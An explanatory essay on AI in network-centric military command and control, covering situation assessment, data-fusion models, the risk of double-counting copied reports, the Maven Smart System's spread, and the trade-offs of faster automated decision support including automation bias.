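# AI in network-centric command and control: fast situation assessment and the risks of automated decision support

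## Network-centric warfare and the decisions it is meant to serve

Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that linking dispersed forces through shared information makes them faster and more effective. American officers and defence researchers developed it in the 1990s, largely by watching how companies used computer networks. It concerns command and control (C2), the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) took on a large role later, once sensors were producing far more data than any staff could look through. Armed forces now use AI to sort that data, help build a shared display of who is where, and suggest what a commander might do next.

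These systems exist to support decisions made by people, so it is useful to take one decision and work through what has to happen before it.

### From a sensor to an order

Suppose a drone films six trucks on a road behind enemy lines at night. The raw video is of little use to a headquarters until a person or an image-recognition program marks the shapes as trucks and adds their position, the time and a guess at their type. A listening post has also picked up a military radio near the same road. Deciding whether the radio belongs to the trucks is a small example of data fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate. Mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot afterwards. The staff may count one convoy twice, or attribute a military radio to a column of civilians.

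The estimate then goes onto the common operating picture, a shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions and activity. The Department of Defense's *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), a report to Congress, describes an Army exercise in which a battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Riera, attacked up a valley with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The opposing force fell back to draw him in, then sent units wide around both flanks to hit him from behind. Riera turned his battalion around to fight them, and he credited his soldiers' training and the new command system. He said he didn't need to see everything on the battlefield, "just the things that are important to me". He is one satisfied user in a report that makes the case for the system, but his remark about leaving things out is useful.

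A display can also be out of date. Wilson (2004) pointed out in *Network Centric Warfare*, a briefing for Congress, that updates arrive late when communications bandwidth runs short. Some units could then attack the positions marked by red icons on their screens after the enemy had moved.

With the trucks on the display, the staff turns to situation assessment, the process of working out what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The understanding a person holds as a result is situation awareness. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and it appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) with its three levels marked:

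- Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation. Six trucks are heading north.
- Level 2 is comprehending what they mean. The trucks carry fuel, and an enemy tank battalion halted to the north yesterday.
- Level 3 is projecting what comes next. The tanks could be moving again by dawn.

A network can show the level 1 facts to hundreds of people at once. Moving from those facts to levels 2 and 3 takes mental work, and Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory as critical limits on it. Adding a tenth feed to a screen leaves less attention for the other nine. More information can therefore reduce a person's awareness, which is presumably why Riera was glad not to have some of it.

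The Department of Defense drew much the same distinction by dividing war into three domains. The trucks are in the physical domain. The icon that represents them is in the information domain, and it may not match what is on the ground. The commander's belief about them is in the cognitive domain and is shaped by training, experience and values, so two commanders can look at the same display and form different beliefs. This complicates a doctrine built on shared awareness, and the department acknowledged that the contents of the cognitive domain are extremely difficult to measure.

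Finally, the staff presents the commander with candidate plans, or courses of action: strike the trucks, block the bridge ahead of them, or keep watching to see where they unload. This step may also involve a decision support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. It might only calculate how long the convoy needs to reach the bridge, or it might rank the three plans. The commander then chooses a plan, and an order goes out.

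### Where the idea came from

None of these steps was new in the 1990s. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the way they fitted together was. Owens (1996), in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, sorted American military technology into sensors, command and control, and "precision force", by which he meant turning knowledge and orders quickly into accurate action. His complaint was about budgeting. The Pentagon bought radar aircraft, satellite links and cruise missiles as if each were a separate purchase, and so missed what they could do in combination. Together, he argued, they would give American forces "dominant battle space knowledge", which ran from automated target recognition up to an opponent's operational plans, and would let them act inside the opponent's decision cycle. (The cycle is an idea associated with the US Air Force officer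 John Boyd, who described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.)

Owens accepted that war would stay confusing. He held only that the side that reduced its own confusion significantly more than its enemy did would win, a more modest claim than his critics sometimes supposed. Johnson and Libicki used a longer version of the essay as the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a collection first printed in 1995. In it, Owens speaks of "near perfect" matching of missions to forces, but also concedes that the hypothesis needed much more analysis before anyone could call it right or wrong.

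The term "network-centric warfare" reached a wide audience in January 1998, when Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published an article on it in the *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute. They wanted the military to think first about the network joining its ships, aircraft and tanks rather than about each platform, much as businesses had. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005), from the Office of Force Transformation, reprints passages in which they trace this change to American economic life, where firms had come to see themselves as parts of a constantly adapting ecosystem.

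In their 1999 book *Network Centric Warfare*, Alberts, Garstka and Stein defined the concept as a way of generating combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and "shooters". The gains they expected included shared awareness, a higher tempo of operations and greater survivability. They acknowledged that it was still "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality", and insisted that networking existing forces would achieve little unless organisation and doctrine also changed. One of their examples is the Battle of Britain in 1940, where they attribute the advantage to radar combined with the changes in command it made possible.

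The book reached a wide audience for a work of military theory. By the Department of Defense's own account, it was translated into Japanese and Korean, and Sun Microsystems, EMC and Boeing reprinted and distributed it. Those firms had products to sell to a networked military. Early readers heard about the theory mostly from people with a stake in its success, although that doesn't make the theory wrong.

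### The causal chain

What makes network-centric warfare a theory, and something more than a shopping list, is a claim about cause and effect. The Office of Force Transformation, a Pentagon office that Cebrowski himself ran by then, stated it as four tenets:

1. A robustly networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the quality of the information and shared situation awareness.
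3. Shared awareness allows collaboration and "self-synchronization", and it increases the speed of command.
4. These together dramatically increase mission effectiveness.

Wilson describes self-synchronization as doing what needs to be done without traditional orders. Speed of command is roughly how fast a force gets from information to a decision and an order.

The convoy example shows how the tenets connect. If the drone crew, the brigade headquarters and an artillery battery share a network, the battery gets the trucks' position when the brigade does. If the battery commander also knows that the trucks carry fuel and that the brigade wants the enemy tanks kept where they are, the guns can be ready before anyone asks for them. The brigade decides sooner, and the tanks stay where they are because the fuel never arrives. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) calls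 this result, at its best, "decision superiority", which means operating so far inside an adversary's decision cycle that many of the adversary's options disappear.

Each connection in the chain can also fail on its own, even when the earlier ones work. The network may carry a wrong report as efficiently as a right one. A correct report may reach a battery commander who is too busy to take it in. Or everyone may share the same mistaken understanding of the situation, and shared awareness will have removed the dissenting view that might have caught the error.

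The Department of Defense's report illustrates this with the Normandy landings of June 1944. Beforehand, the Allies knew the positions of all but two of the forty-odd German divisions in the two army groups facing them. This large advantage in information helped them achieve surprise, but during the landings some craft still attacked the wrong beaches, paratroops came down in the wrong places and aircraft bombed the wrong targets. Information that was good enough for the supreme commander did not help a coxswain identify his beach. The department concluded that a force should measure its information against what it needs for the task, and that a raw comparison with the enemy's equipment is misleading.

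The theory's developers were careful about how much of its causal chain had been shown to be true. The Department of Defense presented the links to Congress as hypotheses, and noted that even for links that seemed obvious in the abstract, the shape of the relationship and the barriers that might block it were unresolved. In *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001) described their knowledge of how the pieces affect one another as "highly immature", and admitted that even people who had seen benefits could not rigorously connect better information to better outcomes.

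Four years later, after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the Office of Force Transformation still called the tenets "a working hypothesis", but in his foreword to the same booklet Cebrowski treated both campaigns as demonstrations of highly effective network-centric operations. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one fits the evidence of the time better. Both wars were lopsided, so it is impossible to separate the network's effect from that of everything else the United States brought to them.

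### Joint all-domain command and control

The phrase "network-centric warfare" gradually went out of fashion in Washington, but the idea carried on. Its main American successor is joint all-domain command and control, a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so that a commander in one service can act on what a sensor in another has found. The department's March 2022 strategy summary organises the work around the verbs "sense", "make sense" and "act", which match Owens's three categories almost exactly. Each service has run its own project within this effort, and the department later added "combined" to the name to bring in allies.

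The larger change is in how shared information becomes human understanding, the least certain step in the old theory. In the 1990s version, people looking at shared displays did most of the interpretation, although Owens had already included automated target recognition in his list. The newer programme gives much more of that work to AI, in products such as the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command.

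### Advice, and how people misuse it

Such software differs from an autonomous weapon, though the two are easily confused. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A munition that circles over the road, identifies the trucks by itself and dives on them would meet that definition. When a program labels the trucks as a military convoy and recommends a strike, an officer still has to approve the strike and someone still has to fire.

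The legal and moral difference between a program that recommends an action and one that decides on it is large, but it can shrink in practice. If an officer has twenty seconds, sees only what the program displays and has approved the last fifty recommendations, the officer still formally makes the decision but may add very little to it. Whether a person's decision is more than a formality depends on how they treat the program's advice, which they can trust too much or too little.

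Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system failed to flag it. For example, an ambulance travelling with the six trucks is plainly visible on the video, but the software doesn't mark it. The officer would have noticed it by checking the video unaided, but doesn't check. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having access to contrary evidence. For example, the software labels the trucks as missile launchers and the officer approves a strike, although the footage on the next screen shows milk tankers.

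Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that should be accepted. It often starts after people see a system make a mistake, and it can persist even when the system makes fewer mistakes than they do. An officer who remembers a recent false alarm may dismiss a correct warning.

Correcting one of these problems can make the other worse. Training that emphasizes the software's failures may lead officers to ignore it, while officers who see it succeed repeatedly may stop checking its output. Designers and commanders want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how often the system is right in the conditions at hand. This is hard to achieve because an accuracy figure measured in clear daylight over desert is a poor guide to performance in a snowy forest at night, and the officer on duty may have no other figure.

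Speed makes all of this more pressing because a staff can use the time it saves in different ways. Suppose software cuts the assessment of a convoy from an hour to six minutes. The staff could use the other fifty-four minutes to check that the trucks are what they appear to be, or to wait and see where they go. It could also assess nine more convoys and send nine more recommendations to the same commander. Both count as faster situation assessment. The four tenets don't determine which will happen, so they leave open when faster assessment improves decisions rather than only increasing their number.

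## How AI is meant to turn reports into a shared picture

A staff that takes an hour to assess a convoy may spend most of it gathering data. Drew Cukor is the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. He said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes his estimate and adds that some analysts worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor was describing a problem his own programme set out to solve, so the figures are rough at best.

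The proposed solution is knowledge management, which means storing, linking and updating what an organisation knows and delivering it to the people who need it. Much of this work is clerical, and AI is proposed because there are far too many records for clerks to handle.

### From separate records to one picture

Suppose a military staff wants to know whether a three-storey building at the edge of a town is an enemy headquarters. A drone has filmed vehicles parked behind it, a listening post has picked up a military radio nearby, and an informant has described guards at the door. But an old municipal map marks the plot as a clinic.

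The first job is to collect all this in a form software can use. The four sources arrive as video, a signal log, a page of prose and a scanned map. Image-recognition and text-extraction programs turn them into records with a place, a time and a description. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a review for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues (2025) count unstructured data among the main obstacles to using AI in command, because software can't take in many of the documents at all.

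Next, the software has to match the records that concern the same object. The informant wrote "the old clinic", the signal log gives a position accurate to two hundred metres, and the drone's record has a building number. A matching program can score each pair of records on how close they are in position, time and description, then join the pairs that score above a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the building's map entry isn't linked to the informant's report, and an officer who clicks on it won't see that the building was a clinic. A threshold that is too loose makes the program link guards at the police station next door to the clinic's entry.

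The joined records then go into an ontology, a common data model that defines the kinds of things the system can describe, their properties and how they can relate to one another. For example, "building" and "unit" might be kinds of things, and "occupies" a relation between them. If someone records that a brigade staff occupies building 31, a program searching for every building occupied by a brigade staff will find it, whatever words the original report used. An ontology also limits what people can record. If each building has a single field for its function, a new entry of "headquarters" replaces the old entry of "clinic", even if the building is still used as both.

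Data fusion turns the joined records into an estimate, such as an 80% chance that the building is a headquarters. The next step is to judge meaning and intent, because the staff also wants to know which units the headquarters controls and whether the vehicles behind it mean that it is about to move.

An officer may then ask, in ordinary English, what the staff knows about building 31. A search program retrieves the records that seem relevant, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and write language, summarises them. The search may miss a record, or the summary may drop the clinic because only one old source mentions it. Van Rijn and colleagues ask staffs to condense data as it moves up the chain of command without leaving out relevant facts. This is hard because someone has to decide what is relevant before knowing what the commander will need.

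The last step is to deliver the estimate. The brigade planning an attack needs it now, the supply depot doesn't need it at all, and an allied headquarters may need a version that leaves out the informant. By then, the work of half a dozen programs appears on the display as one red icon, which looks the same whether the match behind it is good or bad.

### The JDL levels of data fusion

Engineers usually describe the middle of this process with a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defence research. The committee set up its Data Fusion Group in 1985, according to White's *Data Fusion Group Perspective*. A 2025 survey of the field, *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality*, still calls the JDL model the de facto standard.

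*Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) sorts the model's levels by what each one links together. The examples in the table apply this scheme to building 31.

| Level | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Signal assessment | Observations to features | Warm pixels in an infrared image form the outline of a generator |
| 1. Object assessment | Observations to an entity | Three drone passes show the same truck, parked since Tuesday |
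| 2. Situation assessment | Entities to one another | The building, the radio and the trucks together form a brigade headquarters |
| 3. Impact assessment | A situation to someone's goals | With its headquarters working, the brigade could reach the bridge by dawn |
| 4. Process refinement | Resources to tasks | Another drone pass would settle more than another hour of listening |

Level 3 was originally called "threat assessment". Steinberg explains in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that the broader name also covers courses of action. Level 4 is a different kind of activity from the others because it manages the sensors and the processing. Researchers proposed a level 5 in 2003 to cover the people who steer the system. Llinas and colleagues left it out the following year because it was not yet in common use, but the 2025 survey lists it as part of the model.

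JDL levels 1 to 3 closely resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and people confuse them. Endsley's levels describe what a person understands, while the JDL levels describe what a process produces. A program can display a level 3 assessment involving a building before the officer looking at the screen has grasped that the building is there.

The numbering also suggests that the levels must run in order, an assumption Llinas and colleagues warn against. A program can assess the impact of a single truck without first assessing the wider situation, and results from higher levels can feed back into lower ones. If the staff already believes that building 31 is a headquarters, a program might use that belief to interpret a blurred pole on the roof as a command antenna. This can be sensible, since context helps people read blurred pictures too. But if the program then counts the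 antenna as new evidence for a headquarters, it is partly using the belief to confirm itself. Llinas and colleagues also warn that feedback between levels could cycle without end and produce inconsistent conclusions, and they call for a rule that stops the cycle.

### What the early proposals asked for

Knowledge management was already fashionable in companies when armed forces began building networks. In his thesis, *Networked Enabled Capability and Knowledge Management*, Vosper (2005), a British Army signals officer at the Canadian Forces College, argues that a military network is a knowledge-management system. Borrowing from business writers, he defines knowledge management as getting the right knowledge to the right people at the right time. He separates data (a fact without context), information (a fact in context) and knowledge (information that someone can act on), but concedes that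 the line between the last two hardly matters in practice. More importantly, military information expires, so one of the knowledge-management cycles he reproduces includes disposing of what an organisation no longer needs.

Harrington (2002), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Systems and Command and Control Program Concepts*, compared ten candidate systems for US Joint Forces Command. Each was meant to support a common operating picture that individual commanders could tailor, but the systems had different objectives and were at very different stages of development. He recommended common standards and a lead agency for the underlying information grid, and he wanted displays intuitive enough to get through what he called the "glare of information".

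The most ambitious list came from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Information and Knowledge Centric Warfare*, Phister and Plonisch (2004) predicted that forces would move from sharing information to sharing knowledge, and illustrated this with an invented example. A soldier in southern Iraq finds a small detonator with Afghan markings and publishes a note about it on the network. A soldier in northern Iraq publishes one about a fuse with similar origins. A third soldier, in Afghanistan, subscribes to such notes, combines them with his local knowledge and finds a bomb factory in a basement two kilometres away.

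The network in this story only delivers the notes, and a person makes the connection. But Phister and Plonisch also wanted software to do some of the thinking. Their list includes programs that learn patterns from examples, agents that fetch what a decision maker needs, Bayesian estimates of what an adversary will do, and "virtual beings" that imitate a trusted expert and talk to the commander in natural language. It also includes "knowledge pedigree", the ability to tell where a piece of knowledge came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

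Twenty years later, machine learning does a good deal of this. Image detectors learn from labelled examples and handle much of JDL levels 0 and 1. Language models extract names and places from reports, answer questions and write summaries, and an assistant built on one is not far from a virtual being. Language models have also moved into levels 2 and 3, which Llinas and colleagues considered especially hard to automate because they require reasoning. Van Rijn and colleagues expect language models to suggest creative courses of action, but they also list open problems, including small samples, inconsistent data and opponents who feed the system false signals. These problems are most serious for judgements of intent, because an army has few past examples of a particular enemy's plans and the enemy has every reason to disguise the next one.

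Some of the early gains needed no AI. Phister and Plonisch quote Rear Admiral Thomas Zelibor on a carrier battle group that put its reports on shared web pages with chat rooms. He wrote that queries from higher headquarters fell and redundant reports virtually disappeared. He was promoting the Navy's networking programme at the time, but the claim is plausible because staff could look up information instead of asking for it.

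Vosper would probably have attributed that result to habits as much as to web pages. He concluded from the experience of companies that culture and procedure decide whether a knowledge system works, and that technology only supports them. A matching program, for example, can link only the reports that officers file.

### Counting the same report twice

Redundant reports do more harm than wasting time, and a little arithmetic shows why. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

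odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one in ten buildings like number 31 is a headquarters, so the odds before any report are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a source is six times more likely to report a headquarters when the building is one than when it is not. A single report raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 36 to 9, or 80%.

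Now suppose the second source never saw the building and merely repeated the first report. The right answer is still 40%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such buildings are headquarters, and a source flags 60 of the headquarters and 90 of the other buildings. Of the 150 flagged buildings, 40% are headquarters. If an equally accurate, independent source then checked those 150, it would flag 36 of the 60 headquarters and 9 of the 90 others. The share of headquarters would rise to 80% (36 of 45), because the second source would rule out most of the clinics and offices that the first had wrongly flagged. A source that only repeated the first would flag all 150 again, and the share would stay at 40%.

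Software that treats the copy as independent will still show 80%, and one more repetition will raise the figure to 96%. Even a suspicion of copying should lower the figure a lot. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, the correct figure in this example is about 49%, well below 60%, the midpoint between 40% and 80%. It falls below the midpoint because a copy always agrees with its original, so the agreement is itself a reason to suspect copying.

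This kind of copying does not require bad faith. One agency uses another's report in an assessment, the assessment becomes an icon on a map, and a language model includes the icon in a summary that somebody saves. A search the following week can return four records with different authors and dates, all based on one informant's observation of one door. The informant's report can also be counted twice if the analyst had already read it before estimating the starting figure of 10%.

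The date also matters, because headquarters move. If the staff thinks there is an even chance that any headquarters there has left since the informant's visit, the 40% probability drops to 20% (ignoring the chance that a new one has moved in). The age of the information is harder to notice in a copy, which usually carries the date of copying.

Every record therefore needs to show who or what made the observation, when, and which other records derive from it. Llinas and colleagues wrote that successful fusion depends equally on services that supply data's pedigree, metadata and context. Van Rijn and colleagues emphasized clean data, saying that the accuracy of AI recommendations is directly proportional to the reliability of the input. But reliable input isn't enough. The informant's report and its copy could both be perfectly reliable records of what he said, and counting them as separate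 evidence would still give the wrong answer.

The sixfold ratio was also chosen for convenience. A real ratio has to be estimated from past reports that were later confirmed or refuted, and few wartime reports are ever checked this way. If the true ratio were two, a single report would justify a probability of only 18%, and two independent reports 31%.

### Maven Smart System

The main fielded example of this design is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were filming more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in joining up large organisations' data, stepped in and has been the main contractor since. Project Maven also builds the models that detect objects in images, while the Maven Smart System is the platform where people see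 and use the results. According to a Marine Corps message reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the platform is government-owned and contractor-operated, and its data belongs to the Defense Department.

At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that number from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, and industry sources told the institute that it has since grown significantly. Some of the 179 will be different views of the same sensor's output, so the number of independent sources is lower, but the public figure doesn't show by how much.

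Computer-vision models find possible targets in drone or satellite video and mark each one on the screen with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the effects, all in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

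The options on that screen are different ways of hitting the target, compared by time, distance and fuel. None of these measures helps show whether building 31 is a headquarters or a clinic. The same map can also display civilian populations and friendly forces, so an officer who looks may find the information there, but the comparison starts after the target has supposedly been identified.

Users are supposed to check the detection models' labels, which the interface lets them confirm or reject. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its article gives no measurement of rigour or judgement to support this. The option to reject a label lets users disagree with the software, but it doesn't show that busy users do so when they should. Terrill (2026) later quoted the CSIS sentence in *Marines expand use of Maven with new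 AI operational reporting tool*, and a reader who saw it in both places might reasonably mistake it for the view of two separate observers.

Much of what the public knows about Maven's language-model tools comes from Palantir. CSIS is careful to mark this, and credits unpublished company documents for the following:

- Maven Threads lets users run analyses on documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information and tools.
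- Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of language models without writing code.
- A disclosure tool tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, and sends out the products that the rules allow.

The picture of an analyst chatting with an assistant that proposes courses of action also comes from the company's demonstrations. The best-known one, from 2023, showed planned features in an imaginary scenario. Sean Batir, a partly independent source, was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which builds Maven's image-detection models. He told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work on the classified networks, before Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the model's terms of use.

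The CSIS account describes Maven's detection and chat tools in detail but doesn't explain how Maven tracks whether two records share an origin. This tracking matters more than most of the features outsiders can see. The software may do it well, but outsiders can't tell.

Since 7 July 2026, Marine Corps units have had to report operations through a Maven application called ODIN, entering structured data points instead of writing narrative situation reports. Structured entries suit an ontology very well. Software can add up entries from a hundred units at once, and Terrill reports that the service expects to save a good deal of clerical time. But a form may not have room for some things a narrative can include, such as a lieutenant's remark that the guards at the door looked more like hospital porters. Whether ODIN leaves space for such remarks will affect how much doubt reaches the people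 higher up.

Maven has spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was to extend it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cited James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, with the war against Iran in between. Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. The other figures fit that pace until January, after which growth seems to have been slightly slower.

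Terrill (2026) noted in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that some 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used Maven in the month before a training summit in August 2026, though this count doesn't measure how much they used it or for what. Until October, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain units on a single secret network. It now covers every command, including the reserves, on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. The Army has told its staff college to teach Maven to mid-career officers. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven's uses have widened to include logistics, readiness and budgeting.

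In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo described AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of joint all-domain command and control. The command-and-control effort still has gaps that Harrington would recognise. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and that the services were duplicating one another's work. The Pentagon office in charge of Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026) reports that experts want the office to publish more about itself, as it did under its old name (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

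NATO has also adopted Maven to track Russian forces, analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2026 story in *The Times*. Poland signed a five-year contract for the system on 27 November 2026, for about $300 million. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, reports that it is to generate "possible action options" for Polish commanders, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, reports that all of the armed forces will get it. Germany's armed forces do not use it. Palantir has assured Europeans that neither it nor the US government can switch off NATO's version, as Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Palantir versichert Europa*, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

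Shared software makes it easier for allies to exchange a picture of the situation, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If a Polish staff and an American one both conclude that building 31 is a headquarters, and both relied on the same detection model and the same drone footage, a commander should count this as one report and put the probability that the building is a headquarters at 40%.

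## The theoretical case for faster situation assessment

Armed forces buy systems like Maven largely to save time. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War declared that "speed wins". It ordered monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. It also told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The department didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches its users' intentions. It also didn't explain why speed wins, beyond calling military AI a race. Most officers would give John Boyd's explanation.

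### Boyd's loop

Boyd, a fighter pilot who went on to teach air combat, argued that a fighter able to lose and regain energy faster than its opponent could choose when to engage, and could make an attacker overshoot. He then extended the idea to war in general, where each side repeats the decision cycle that Owens wrote about. The cycle is called the OODA loop, for observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which reproduces his briefing slides from 1987, recommends completing the loop faster than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop.

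Suppose a defending commander sees a threat to a bridge and sends a company to hold it. By the time the company arrives, the attackers have moved to a ford downstream. He sends the company to the ford, and the attackers move again. Each order made sense when he gave it but was out of date by the time the company could carry it out. After this happens two or three times, he may stop trusting his own reports. Boyd wanted to cause this confusion more than he wanted to gain ground.

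The advantage comes from being faster than the enemy. Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and stretch out the enemy's, so jamming a radio can work as well as buying a faster computer. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, notes that Boyd's OODA loop suited an environment with limited inputs, and that people now use it widely to explain what AI could do for armies. A headquarters may have several hundred reports to read, far more than a pilot has to take in when watching one opponent in a dogfight.

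### What a faster assessment saves

Suppose a force takes 60 minutes from sighting a target to striking it, with 40 minutes spent on assessment and 20 on the decision, the order and the strike. If software made assessment ten times faster, the full cycle would take 24 minutes, making it 2.5 times faster. Even instant assessment would leave 20 minutes, so speeding up assessment alone could make the cycle at most three times faster.

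The step that people wanted to speed up now takes 4 minutes out of 24. Any further gain has to come from the other 20 minutes, which include the commander's thinking time. Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College describes this shift in *Untying the OODA Loop*, arguing that the deliberate step of deciding becomes the bottleneck at extreme speeds.

A cycle 2.5 times faster can still matter a great deal if the target moves. If a missile launcher drives off at 30 km/h as soon as the drone loses sight of it, after 60 minutes it could be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After 24 minutes the radius is 12 km and the area about 450 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so the faster cycle leaves about a sixth as much ground to search. Having to keep to roads would shrink both areas, but the faster cycle would still leave less to search.

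However, the whole delay between locating a target and striking it matters, including the parts that software doesn't shorten. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that knowing where a mobile nuclear launcher is at a given moment isn't enough to hit it, because the launcher will have moved by the time its position is passed on and a weapon arrives.

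Missile defence is the clearest case for faster situation assessment. In *The Golden Dome Proposal*, the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) divides an intercontinental missile's flight into about three minutes of boost, while its motors burn, then 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space and some 30 seconds of final descent. The American "Golden Dome" plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost. In a talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb calculated that a missile from the nearest Russian base would need to boost for only 150 seconds to reach Seattle. The defence could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition, and it would usually need another 30 seconds or more to confirm that the rocket was a missile on an attacking path.

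That leaves at most 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight, and a minute's discussion among officers would use up most of it. Allowing more time for the decision requires more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. Lamb calculates that with 30 seconds for assessment, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors to stop a single missile and 40,000 to stop ten. He opposes the scheme, partly because having so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake. His figures imply that anyone who builds such a system will have to leave most of the assessment to machines.

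Another argument for speed is that a force can collect more data than its analysts can review. Suppose its drones record 500 hours of video a day and its analysts can watch 160. A careful analyst might find more vehicles in the remaining 340 hours than a detection program would, but no analyst has time to watch them. Even a program that misses a third of the vehicles is therefore an improvement over missing all of them.

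Finally, a staff can use the time it saves to think. In the 60-minute example, faster assessment frees 36 minutes. If the staff used 16 of them to look for reasons why the target might be something else, the cycle would take 40 minutes and still be one and a half times as fast as before. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to nuclear warning, where software that spots a launch sooner gives leaders more time to consider whether it is real. This is probably the most attractive argument for AI in command, because commanders could gain both speed and judgement. But it depends on commanders choosing to use the time this way.

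### More proposals for the same reviewers

They may choose to handle more targets instead. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at all hours, in shifts, which gives 14,400 minutes of review a day. Suppose also that 2% of the software's proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch a smaller share of the wrong proposals when they rush. These figures are again illustrative.

| | 1,000 proposals a day | 5,000 proposals a day |
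|---|---|---|
| Review time for each | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 4 | 50 |

Proposals rise fivefold, and wrong approvals rise twelve and a half times. The larger volume accounts for a factor of five and haste for the remaining factor of two and a half. To get back to four errors per thousand proposals without slowing down, the force would need either software that was wrong only 0.8% of the time or forty more reviewers for each shift. Hiring those reviewers would bring back the sort of cost the software was supposed to remove.

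The faster system also yields 4,900 correct proposals instead of 980, and a commander might reasonably accept the extra errors if each correct proposal removes a gun that is shelling a town. But a proposal counts as correct here if it identifies the target correctly, whether or not the target was worth striking, and the five-thousandth target on the list is likely to matter less than the first. The result also depends heavily on the drop from 80% to 50%, and only experiments on reviewers can show whether a drop that large is realistic.

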